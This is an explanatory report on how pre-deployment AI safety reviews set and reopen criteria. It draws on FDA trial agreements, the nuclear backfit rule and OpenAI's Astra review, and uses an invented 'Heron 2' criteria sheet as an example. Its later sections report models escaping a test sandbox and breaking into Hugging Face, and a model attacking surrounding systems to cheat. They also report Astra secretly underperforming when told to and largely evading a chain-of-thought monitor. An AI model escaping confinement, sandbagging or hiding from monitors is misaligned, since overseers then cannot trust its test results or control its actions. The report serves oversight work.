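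The safeguard entry must define what counts as stopping an attack. If the filter blocks the last two steps of a ten-step answer, the attacker has still received eight. Reviewers could reasonably count this attack as stopped or not stopped, but they should choose before they know how many such cases there will be.

### Criteria that most people cannot read

Written criteria are not always public. In August 2026 the White House said it had finished its voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release, but would not describe the contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that the cyber threshold that determines which models the framework covers is classified, and that developers and researchers will learn it only "as appropriate". The president's order does not classify the framework itself.

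People briefed at the White House told Axios' *Scoop* that the framework covers closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer keeps to itself, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. But they said it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk, so even a company with a copy would have to guess which models it covers. The state of the art also changes over time, so a model could qualify in August but not in November because a competitor had released a better one.

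Companies want to know early whether a model they are developing will fall under the framework, but officials encouraged them to submit models as close to release as possible. A developer might therefore learn of a problem with only weeks left to fix it.

There are good reasons for some secrecy. Disclosing a cyber test might reveal weaknesses in real systems or show foreign governments which abilities American officials fear most. A developer that has the questions can also train a model to handle them without making it any safer.

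These reasons apply mainly to the tasks. A developer can plan without seeing them if it knows the kind of harm being tested, the number of tasks, the tools allowed and the pass limit. If the limit is public, a developer may be tempted to keep adjusting its model until the model scores just below the limit. Reviewers can reduce that risk by using new tasks for the final test, but if the limit is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials moved it.

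If a limit must stay secret, officials can still create evidence that they did not change it. They could leave a dated copy with an independent inspector, or publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a word. Either step would make it harder to rewrite the limit after seeing a result, though it would not help a developer plan.

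### Perplexity as a common yardstick

OpenAI has proposed a measure that would leave much less to interpretation. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. If it gives the correct token at position *i* a probability *pᵢ*, then over *N* tokens:

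log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N)

Perplexity is *e* raised to this number. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower scores are better. Researchers also call log-perplexity "pretraining loss".

OpenAI published scores for 13 of its models on a fixed sample from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast.

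On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made the measure part of a larger proposal. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. But as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposal did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

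Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 summarised these drawbacks in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

Kaplan's main objection is that perplexity does not reflect what happens after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to reward a model for good results on practice tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though o3 scored higher on a combined measure of ability (149 to 137). Lorica (2026) made a similar comparison in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reporting that GPT-4o had about the same loss as o3 but scored only 127, and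 that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Kaplan also thinks that developers could easily make a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) share this worry and point out that someone could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would score very badly on ordinary text because perplexity heavily penalises confident mistakes. If a model gave one token in 100 a probability of one in a million, those tokens would contribute about 0.14 to its log-perplexity. If OpenAI's scale uses the same units, that is most of a year's progress at the recent rate.

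The third drawback is that developers barred from improving pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, explains that models can get different scores because they divide text into tokens differently or were trained on different data. Pachocki acknowledged this difficulty. Comparing each model with its predecessors from the same developer would avoid some of it, but would not produce a limit that applies to all developers.

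Kaplan would also track a model's abilities once all its training is finished, its capacity to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measure the danger more directly but are harder to express in one number. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would help as one of several measures, and is at least harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument. For a pre-deployment review, perplexity looks more useful as an early warning than as a basis for the final decision. A sharp fall during training could prompt a developer to prepare stricter tests, but a model with a steady score should still be tested.

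### What reviewers learn only by grading

However carefully reviewers write their criteria, some problems appear only when they start to apply them. For *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners use a tool for evaluating the output of language models. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to add criteria and reinterpret the ones they had, which the researchers called "criteria drift". The study was small and concerned ordinary software quality, but safety reviewers who grade long transcripts are likely to face the same difficulty.

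Suppose the rule is that a model has helped an attacker if it gives "usable instructions". In the thirtieth transcript, the model gives the right steps in the wrong order, then corrects itself when the user complains. The rule does not make clear whether this counts, so the grader has to decide, and may have graded a similar answer differently that morning.

Reviewers can find many of these cases by practising on an older model already on sale. Two people grade the same transcripts separately, discuss their disagreements and rewrite the rule until they mostly agree. They then freeze the wording before anyone looks at the new model's answers. If they have to change it later, they should regrade every transcript. But practice won't reveal behaviour that the older model never showed, so the rules for interpreting answers cannot be completely frozen.

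### A filled-in criteria sheet

The following sheet covers only cyberattacks and is for an invented model, Heron 2, which its developer wants to release as a successor to Heron 1. "Frozen" entries can't change until a later review, while "reopenable" entries can change during this one if the stated condition occurs.

| Item | What the reviewers wrote | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Heron 2 as of 1 March, with web access and a tool for running code | Reopenable if the developer changes the model or its tools |
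| Governing rules | Version 4.1 of the developer's safety framework; this sheet expires after 90 days | Frozen |
| Harm | Break-ins that disrupt a company or expose its customers' data | Reopenable if new evidence shows a serious harm that the sheet leaves out |
| Threshold | A person with no security training could break into a typical company network, but could not do so with a search engine and the AI models on sale on 1 January | Reopenable if a real attack shows that the description is wrong |
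| Test | 50 unpublished tasks, with one four-hour attempt at each | Reopenable if a task is faulty or its answer has leaked |
| Grading | A task counts as solved if the model obtains a specified file | Reopenable if the model finds a route that the wording does not cover; reviewers then regrade every task |
| Pass rule | At most 10 tasks solved; if reviewers remove faulty tasks, at most a fifth of the rest, rounded down | Frozen |
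| Safeguard | If Heron 2 fails, a filter must stop 950 of 1,000 trial attacks; partial success counts as not stopped | Required number frozen; attack methods reopenable if someone finds a new one |
| Inherited result | Heron 1's filter resisted attacks in French and Spanish, and Heron 2 uses the same filter | Reopenable if the filter has changed |
| People | The tester, judge and decision-maker, by name | Reopenable if one of them leaves |

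The pass limit is frozen because Heron 2's own score is not evidence of how many tasks a dangerous model would solve. Even a disappointing score, such as 12, would therefore not be a reason to change the limit of 10. Faulty or leaked tasks are a good reason to change it, but the sheet already contains the formula for doing so, so nobody has to negotiate a new limit after seeing the score.

The 90-day expiry works like the FAA's time limit. Without the expiry, the developer could open a review early to lock in a lenient standard and submit the finished model a year later. If testing takes longer than 90 days, the reviewers have to write a new sheet under the framework in force at that point, and might have to repeat tests that Heron 2 had already passed.

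## How drug and nuclear regulators reopen an agreed standard

The criteria sheet for Heron 2 lists the conditions under which reviewers may change an entry. It does not specify who decides whether a condition has occurred, how strong the evidence must be, or what the developer can do if it disagrees. American drug and nuclear regulators have had written rules on these points for decades, and companies have tested them in disputes over large sums.

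### What the FDA agrees to before a trial

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States usually has to show in clinical trials that it works. The final trials can take years, so the company wants to know beforehand whether the FDA will accept their design. Since 1997, companies have been able to ask for a written agreement on this through a procedure called a special protocol assessment. FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018) describes the steps:

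1. The company meets FDA staff to discuss the trial and what it is meant to prove.
2. Before enrolling anyone, the company submits the complete protocol (the plan of the trial), including the statistical analysis, the reasons for its main choices and specific questions for the agency.
3. The FDA replies within 45 days, or explains within that time why it needs longer, for example to consult outside experts. If the company revises the protocol unprompted, the FDA normally treats the request as withdrawn, and a new request starts a new 45 days.
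4. If the two sides agree, the FDA puts the agreement in writing. It covers the features that matter most for approval, such as who can join the trial, the dose, the analysis and the endpoint, which is the outcome the trial measures.

The FDA agrees only that a trial of this design could support approval. It judges the results later along with everything else in the application, and does not promise to approve the drug even if the trial succeeds. A company that fails to get an agreement may still run the trial at its own risk.

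Once testing has begun, the agreement can change only if the company and the FDA both agree in writing, or if the director of the FDA division reviewing the drug decides that a "substantial scientific issue" has since come to light and is essential to judging whether the drug is safe or works. The FDA's examples include data that cast doubt on the endpoint, safety problems with similar drugs, a major shift in how doctors diagnose or treat the disease, and false or missing information in the company's request.

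An FDA director who is considering withdrawing an agreement must write to the company with the reasons and offer a meeting, where the company can present its data. If the director goes ahead, the director sets out the evidence in a second letter. The company can have another meeting and then appeal to more senior officials. The FDA also tries to find other agreements affected by the same issue and warn those companies, which makes it harder to change the standard for one drug alone.

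The legal ground is looser than it looks, because the issue must be identified after testing began but the underlying facts can be older. The FDA accepts that a "reevaluation" of existing knowledge may be enough, so in principle a new director could reread old studies and reach a different conclusion. Much therefore depends on what counts as "substantial". FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* noted that the agency's 2002 guidance did not explain the term. While the FDA was revising that guidance, the biotechnology trade group BIO (2016) asked for a fuller description. The final version includes the examples above but still leaves the FDA to decide case by case.

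The FDA has rarely used this power. Its main drug centre made more than 1,000 of these agreements between 1997 and 2016 and withdrew fewer than 1% of them.

### Amarin's fish oil trial

One of the withdrawn agreements concerned Vascepa, a purified fish oil sold by the drug company Amarin. The FDA approved it in 2012 for people with very high levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. FDAnews' *Amarin Loses Latest Appeal for Vascepa SPA* explains that Amarin then sought approval for a larger group, people at high risk of heart disease who were already taking statins and had less severely raised triglycerides.

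The FDA agreed to the design of a trial called ANCHOR, whose endpoint was the change in patients' triglycerides rather than the number of heart attacks. This is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. ANCHOR needed only 702 patients and 12 weeks, while a trial that counts heart attacks needs thousands of patients and several years. But a surrogate is useful only if a drug that improves it also improves the real outcome.

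ANCHOR met its goal in 2011, when the higher dose cut triglycerides by about a fifth compared with placebo. By then, evidence from other drugs had begun to cast doubt on the surrogate. ACCORD Lipid (2010) tested adding fenofibrate to a statin, and AIM-HIGH (2011) and HPS2-THRIVE (2013) tested adding niacin. Both drugs lower triglycerides, but neither significantly reduced heart attacks and strokes in these trials, which together enrolled more than 34,000 people.

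In October 2013 an FDA advisory panel recommended against the wider use of Vascepa. Amarin disclosed on 29 October that the FDA had withdrawn the agreement, and Citeline's *RESCINDED* reported that Amarin's shares fell 16% in after-hours trading. According to BioCentury's *Vascepa icosapent ethyl regulatory update*, the FDA no longer considered a fall in triglycerides enough to show that a drug reduces cardiovascular risk in patients with levels below 500 mg/dL.

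Amarin appealed, but the FDA's Office of New Drugs at first refused to consider the appeal on procedural grounds, according to FDAnews' *FDA Rejects Amarin’s Appeal on Vascepa ANCHOR SPA*. Amarin then lost at a lower level, appealed to the office again and lost there too. When The Pink Sheet published *Amarin Adrift* in September 2014, more than ten months had passed since the withdrawal. The FDA turned down the wider use in April 2015.

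Amarin was already running a much larger trial, REDUCE-IT, which counted heart attacks, strokes and related events directly. The trial followed 8,179 statin users for about five years and had results in 2018. Such events occurred in 17.2% of people on Vascepa and 22.0% of those on placebo, or about one fewer person with an event for every 21 treated. The FDA broadened the drug's approved use in December 2019, according to BioWorld's *Vascepa*.

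Amarin's drug does appear to work, but the FDA was right to doubt triglycerides as an endpoint. In REDUCE-IT, patients benefited about equally whether or not their triglycerides fell to a normal level, so much of the benefit probably came from something other than lowering triglycerides. In the 2022 PROMINENT trial, researchers tested another drug, pemafibrate, in about 10,500 people with diabetes whose triglycerides were in the same range as those of ANCHOR's patients. It lowered triglycerides by about a quarter but did not reduce cardiovascular events. Under an agreement like ANCHOR's, the triglyceride result might have been enough to win approval.

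Even Vascepa's benefit is somewhat uncertain. The placebo in REDUCE-IT was mineral oil. Cholesterol and signs of inflammation rose in the patients who took it, which may have made Vascepa look more effective than it was. A trial of a different purified fish oil, with corn oil as the placebo, found no benefit.

Amarin's best argument was that the FDA acted late. Two of the three outside trials had reported by the middle of 2011, but the FDA withdrew the agreement more than two years later, when it already had ANCHOR's successful result and was due to decide on the application within two months. FDA Law Blog notes that withdrawing an agreement when a study is complete or nearly complete makes all such agreements less valuable. The outside trials were also indirect evidence, since they tested other drugs and their typical patient had lower triglycerides than ANCHOR required.

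Still, the FDA did not change the standard because of ANCHOR's result. It knew that the trial had succeeded, but its reason came from other trials and would have counted against the endpoint whatever ANCHOR had found.

### uniQure's gene therapy

The Dutch company uniQure had no special protocol agreement for AMT-130, its gene therapy for Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder. Surgeons infuse the therapy into the brain once. In December 2024 the company announced that the FDA had agreed to a route to accelerated approval, which lets the agency act on early evidence and require confirmation later (uniQure, 2024). The company would use its existing early trials and compare treated patients with untreated people in a separate database, known as an external control.

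The following year, the company said it had also agreed with the FDA on its statistical analysis, according to Shapiro's *uniQure eyes 2026 for AMT-130 approval application in US*. In September 2025, uniQure reported that the disease had progressed 75% more slowly over three years in treated patients than in the external control group. The table gives the FDA's position at each stage, as uniQure described it.

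| When uniQure reported it | The FDA's position on the early trials |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | They may serve as the primary basis for an application |
| December 2025 | They are currently unlikely to provide the primary evidence for one |
| March 2026 | The FDA cannot agree that they are sufficient |
| June 2026 | The three-year analysis is acceptable as the primary basis |

The second entry comes from uniQure (2025), which reported the final minutes of a 29 October 2025 meeting. The third comes from uniQure's letter to patients (2026). By then the FDA wanted a new trial in which some patients would have sham surgery, an imitation operation without the therapy.

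The FDA disputes that it changed its position in 2025. In March 2026 a senior official, speaking anonymously, told reporters on a call that the agency had asked for an internal control group from the beginning. According to BioSpace's *FDA Official Fires Back at UniQure, Doubles Down on Sham-Controlled Trial*, the official had asked staff to search for any written record or minutes of a promise to accept the external comparison and said that "there is no such promise made". KFGO reported that the official said the agency had given only its typical advice, that uniQure could run whatever study it wanted and the FDA would look at the data critically.

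The official also attacked the evidence. According to Erman and Singh of Reuters, the official accepted that the treated patients had done 75% better than the people in the database, but said the comparison was unfair because the people in the database had not had surgery and so could not have had a placebo effect. The official called an earlier comparison with patients who had sham surgery "stone cold negative".

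uniQure called the official's statements "incomplete or entirely incorrect". It had described the agency's new position as "a drastic change", according to Tirrell, in *FDA goes on offense amid surge of criticism for recent drug decisions*, and other companies made similar complaints about their own drugs.

Both accounts could be partly true, because the FDA could have agreed to consider the data without agreeing that they proved anything. But if uniQure's summary of the minutes is accurate, the FDA doubted in late 2025 that the data could even support an application. That is hard to reconcile with the December 2024 announcement unless uniQure had overstated what the FDA had told it. The objections were not new, since everyone involved knew in 2024 that the people in the database had not had surgery, and the sham comparison dated from several years earlier.

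The FDA then accepted the three-year analysis it had rejected in March. This reversal followed the departures of two senior officials, Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, and some analysts thought their successors might be more flexible (Bell, 2026, *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA*). The FDA also became open to a confirmatory trial without sham surgery. The trial will give the therapy to two-thirds of about 200 patients and standard care to the rest, according to secwatch.observer's *FDA accepts uniQure's Huntington's gene therapy BLA, grants Priority Review* (2026).

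uniQure applied for approval on 2 September 2026. Later that month the therapy missed its main endpoint at four years, and the company's shares fell 41% in a day, according to Nexithon Technologies' *uniQure's Huntington's Gene Therapy Reaches the FDA on a Missed Endpoint* (2026). The FDA nonetheless accepted the application for review on 2 November. HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* gives 1 May 2027 as the target date for a decision, and the agency tentatively plans to consult an advisory committee first. The four-year result is new evidence about the therapy, so the FDA would have a better reason to change its position now than it gave in March.

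### Why meeting minutes bind less

Under the FDA's general regulations, informal advice from an employee, even in writing, is that person's best judgement at the time and does not commit the agency. An agreement recorded in the minutes of the meeting held before the final stage of trials carries more weight. The FDA must presume that a study following such an agreement has an adequate design, barring a significant scientific development. But people can still disagree about whether the minutes record an agreement, and uniQure's meetings may not have been of this kind.

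A special protocol agreement leaves less room for dispute because the FDA has answered specific questions about a complete protocol, and the law specifies who can withdraw the agreement and on what ground. If uniQure had held one, a division director could have withdrawn it only by citing a scientific issue identified since the trials began. The director would have struggled to present the lack of surgery among patients in the database as a new issue.

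uniQure could not have obtained such an agreement in 2024 for trials it was already running, because the FDA does not accept requests for ongoing trials. This limits how useful the procedure is for products whose developers learn what to measure only as they go along. AI developers are often in that position. One that receives an encouraging email from an outside evaluator halfway through a review has something like uniQure's minutes, and should ask the evaluator to sign a change to the criteria sheet instead.

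### The nuclear backfit rule

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors, which run for decades while knowledge of their risks improves. When the NRC requires a change to an approved plant, it calls the change a backfit. The definition in eCFR's *Backfitting* (section 50.109 of the nuclear regulations) covers changes to equipment, design and operating procedures, including those that result from a new staff interpretation of an old rule. By the same logic, an AI reviewer who began to read "significantly help" more strictly would be adding a requirement, even if the framework's wording stayed the same.

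The NRC can normally require a backfit only if it would substantially increase overall protection and the gain would justify the cost. Staff must prepare a documented analysis. Depending on the case, they consider the risk to the public, workers' exposure to radiation, the cost of shutting the plant during the work, and whether the change would make the plant more complicated and so less safe. The agency's Executive Director for Operations, or someone the director designates, must approve the analysis.

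If a plant's yearly risk of a serious accident were 10 in a million, a cheap valve that reduced it to 9.9 in a million would probably not qualify, because the gain is not substantial. A new containment building that halved the risk might bring a substantial gain but cost too much to justify. A backup pump that halved the risk for a few million dollars would have a good chance of meeting both conditions.

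These conditions do not apply if the change is necessary for "adequate protection", the minimum level of safety that a plant must have. The NRC must then require the change whatever it costs, although it can consider cost when choosing between equally adequate solutions. The conditions also do not apply when the NRC redefines what level is adequate, or when a plant is breaking an existing rule or commitment. Officials still have to document why an exception applies, but if the danger is urgent they can act first and write the explanation afterwards.

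After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the NRC relied on the backfit rule's adequate-protection exception when it ordered plants to prepare equipment for a long loss of power. It also ordered better instruments for measuring the water level in spent fuel pools, but for that order it exempted itself from the rule. Because the NRC can exempt itself, the rule binds it only partly, though it did make this exemption public.

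In another case the rule did restrain the agency. In 2015 NRC staff told the power company Exelon that its Byron and Braidwood plants did not comply with requirements for certain valves, and that no cost analysis was therefore needed. But the NRC had accepted the company's safety case years earlier. Exelon appealed, and in 2016 the Executive Director overturned the decision because the staff had changed their view rather than found a breach. A developer could raise the same objection if a new reviewer decided that its last three models should never have passed.

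The backfit rule may change under President Trump's May 2025 order that the NRC revise its regulations wholesale. The text in force in mid-July 2026 still dated from a 2024 amendment. Although in March none of the rules in NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* had backfitting in its title, NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposes changes to the part of the regulations that contains the backfit rule. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 26 February 2027 as the expected date for the final version.

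The backfit rule protects plants from new burdens. It does not require the NRC to show that removing an old one is safe.

### A reopening clause for AI reviews

The two procedures have much the same design, although Congress and the NRC created them for different reasons.

| | Special protocol assessment | Backfit rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for a change | A substantial scientific issue identified after testing began | A substantial increase in protection |
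| What the regulator must show | The issue is essential to judging safety or effectiveness | The gain justifies the cost |
| Who decides | The director of the reviewing division | The Executive Director for Operations or a designee |
| Written reason | A letter setting out the evidence, after notice and the offer of a meeting | A documented analysis |
| Serious danger | The FDA can halt an unsafe trial despite the agreement | The NRC ignores the cost test and can explain its action afterwards |

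A criteria sheet could include a clause on the same lines. For Heron 2, it might read:

> After testing starts, reviewers may change a reopenable entry only because of evidence found since they signed this sheet. The evidence must show that the entry misdescribes the harm or that the test does not measure it properly. Heron 2's score alone is not enough, but its transcripts may reveal a faulty task. Whoever proposes the change must show that it would be justified even if it moved the verdict the other way. The developer has two days to respond. A named person who has no part in launching the model then decides within three days and records the old and new wording and the reason. If the evidence suggests that release could cause deaths or severe damage, that person can block release immediately and give the written reason within three days.

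The deadlines are short because AI reviews often last only weeks. The FDA has 45 days to consider a protocol, which is longer than the 30 days of early access that the June 2026 executive order allows the government. Many AI models are superseded by newer ones in less time than Amarin's appeal took. An AI developer could still appeal, but the decision would often come too late for the model under review and would mainly affect later reviews.

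Someone also has to decide what happens during a dispute. A new drug stays off the market, whereas a nuclear plant normally keeps running, and the NRC cannot delay a licensing decision because a backfit analysis is unfinished. The drug regulator's approach is safer for an unreleased AI model, because a developer that could sell the model during the dispute would benefit from prolonging the dispute. But the hold needs a time limit, or a reviewer could block a model indefinitely by never reaching a decision. One solution is to keep the old wording if the named person misses the deadline, unless there is evidence of serious danger.

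Changes by mutual consent are more troublesome. The FDA and a drug company can change an agreement whenever both sign, which is reasonable because the FDA does not profit from the drug. When an AI developer reviews its own model, its safety team and its executives can both sign a weaker standard without any outsider agreeing to it. The Heron 2 clause therefore leaves out the FDA's option of changing an entry by consent alone. For a stronger check, a developer could have an outside evaluator decide, at least on changes that make a criterion easier to meet.

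The NRC's cost test would work poorly for AI reviews. Nuclear engineers have decades of operating records and detailed models of how accidents develop, so they can estimate how much a new pump would reduce the risk. AI reviewers cannot credibly say that another filter would cut the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. A clause requiring such a number would either prevent reviewers from adding any safeguard or encourage them to invent the number. The case for protecting developers from new requirements is also weaker when they can add a safeguard without rebuilding the product. A filter may take days to install, while a nuclear plant might have to shut down for months for an upgrade.

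Scientific surprises are also more common in AI. The FDA can keep more than 99% of its agreements because the science behind an endpoint usually doesn't change during a trial. In an AI review, someone may publish a new way around models' refusals almost any week. If reviewers could renegotiate the standard after every such discovery, the sheet would provide little stability. To prevent this, the Heron 2 sheet lets testers add new attack methods but not change the number of attacks the filter must stop.

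## Responding to new evidence while an AI model is under review

In July 2026, while OpenAI was developing a model called Astra, it disclosed that some of its other models had escaped from a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In early August, tests of Astra itself showed a large advance in hacking ability. OpenAI released Astra less than a month later, after changing its tests, its safeguards and the rules for its training environments.

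### The review of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous hacking ability, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets. This wording dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

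OpenAI first responded to the break-in by stopping frontier models from working in its research clusters if they could run code or reach the internet. It let each kind of work resume once that work met new rules. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The pause covered some of Astra's training, although Astra had played no part in the break-in.

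On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. Earlier models had rated no higher than High. The company stopped any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI voluntarily told the administration about the delay in releasing Astra.

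By 18 August the two-week pause was over, but OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run while it used smaller ones to check its safeguards. It also said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not follow with its own pause, arguing that its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one.

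On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run for future versions of Astra. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and said in the same announcement that the safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and the extra safety work had delayed the release by some weeks.

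There was strong evidence for the rating, but also some evidence against it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which experts supervised Astra but could not give it ideas. In these tests, Astra broke into a widely used browser and took control of a well-protected operating system, using previously unknown flaws. But Irregular, an outside security firm, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the firm's seven hardest challenges.

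The framework doesn't say how many systems count as many, and it leaves the rating to a judgement of all the evidence, so two careful reviewers could disagree about whether Astra could defeat "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI chose the stricter rating, Critical. If that was a mistake, it caused some unnecessary delay and inconvenience, whereas a mistaken High rating could have put a Critical model on sale with weaker protection.

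### What stayed fixed and what changed

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the announcement of 1 September, repeats the 2025 definition of the threshold almost word for word. It leaves out "tool-augmented", but this made no difference because OpenAI tested Astra with tools. Most of the other layers changed during the summer.

| Layer | Before | By Astra's release |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Included older hacking tests that had become too easy for new models | Four public benchmarks, two internal ones and expert-supervised attacks on real software |
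| Training environment | Monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools | Monitoring covered all of Astra's work with tools, and OpenAI isolated risky work more strictly from the internet |
| Safeguards | Refusals, filters and checks on suspicious accounts | Stronger versions of these, plus live monitoring of Astra for unauthorised actions |
| Access to advanced hacking abilities | Vetted security organisations | A small group of testers first, with vetted organisations to follow |

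Most of these changes made the review harder to pass, or at least more informative. For instance, one internal benchmark used recently disclosed flaws because Astra might have seen older ones in training. Because the wording of the Critical threshold was already public, OpenAI could not quietly redefine it after seeing what Astra could do.

### Who judged the safeguards, and by what standard

OpenAI's leaders made the final decision, on the recommendation of the company's Safety Advisory Group. Under OpenAI's framework, the leaders appoint the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group. A board committee can review the leaders' decisions, and the board can reverse them. Outside organisations tested Astra, but they have no vote under the framework.

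The standard they applied is harder to identify. The 2025 framework lists the security practices OpenAI requires for a High model and gives examples of suitable safeguards. For a Critical model, it gives only one instruction, to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified the safeguards and security such a model needs. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out this gap when OpenAI published the framework. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but its announcement of Astra's rating mentions no new version.

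OpenAI paused only parts of Astra's development. The company could argue that the instruction to halt applies only until a Critical standard exists, and that the rules it wrote in August supplied one. The September announcement requires safeguards to "robustly prevent" criminals from using Astra's most dangerous abilities, and to quickly detect and contain harmful actions that Astra takes on its own. Neither requirement has a pass mark, and OpenAI published both in the same post where it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient. A more detailed internal report may contain a firmer standard, but outsiders can't check whether OpenAI set it before seeing the results.

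Much of the published evidence compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship. In a set of attempts to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. In a simulation that gave models a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems, Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but Sol was not a Critical model, and the comparison doesn't show how much better the safeguards on a more dangerous model need to be.

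Some of the new evidence suggested that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI relies partly on automated monitors that read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. When testers told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read only this reasoning caught less than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all cases for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect Astra secretly underperforming on tests. UK AISI found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but ran out of time to test whether it could do so while working as an agent.

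OpenAI disclosed these results and released the model anyway, reasoning that Astra hid things mainly when testers told it to and broke safety rules less often than Sol in ordinary tests. That judgement is defensible, but it depends on tests that a model could distort if it can secretly underperform. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not show that Astra will be reliable in other settings.

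### An outside restriction without a stated criterion

OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 at the request of the US government, after showing officials the model and its launch plans. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) does not give the government's reason or name a criterion that the model had failed. The nearest published criterion, the Critical threshold, would not have required the restriction, because Sol had found flaws in two browsers but had not turned them into a complete working attack.

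OpenAI's own reason for a phased release was that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model. But it also objected to the government's process, so it is unclear how cautious the launch would have been without the request.

Accounts differ on how much control officials had. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which might mean only that it gave officials a list. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the government had to clear customers before they could use the model. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, described customer-by-customer approval and noted that this went beyond the voluntary reviews in the president's order of 2 June.

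The restriction ended with about as little explanation as it began. OpenAI had promised wider access "in the coming weeks" but did not say what the preview had to show first. Twelve days after the launch, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. If officials learned something reassuring in those twelve days, disclosing it could have helped other developers prepare for their own reviews.

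Officials sometimes have to act before they can explain why, and some of their evidence may be secret. They could still give a reason afterwards, as nuclear regulators do after an emergency order, and name the layer of safeguards that worried them even if they kept the details classified. A developer would learn far more from "We doubt that the filters will hold" than from a request to slow down.

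### When the tests no longer settle the question

A test can rule out an ability only if the model fails it. Once a model passes nearly every test, reviewers have to judge whether it could also do the real job. Anthropic reached this point with a threshold for AI research. Under its policy at the time, a model crossed the threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic would then have to make a written case identifying the main risks of the model pursuing its own aims and explaining how the company had reduced them.

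In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Because it did not want to rely on those assessments alone, it published a sabotage risk report on the model. This kept a promise it had made when releasing the previous model, Opus 4.5, to publish such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

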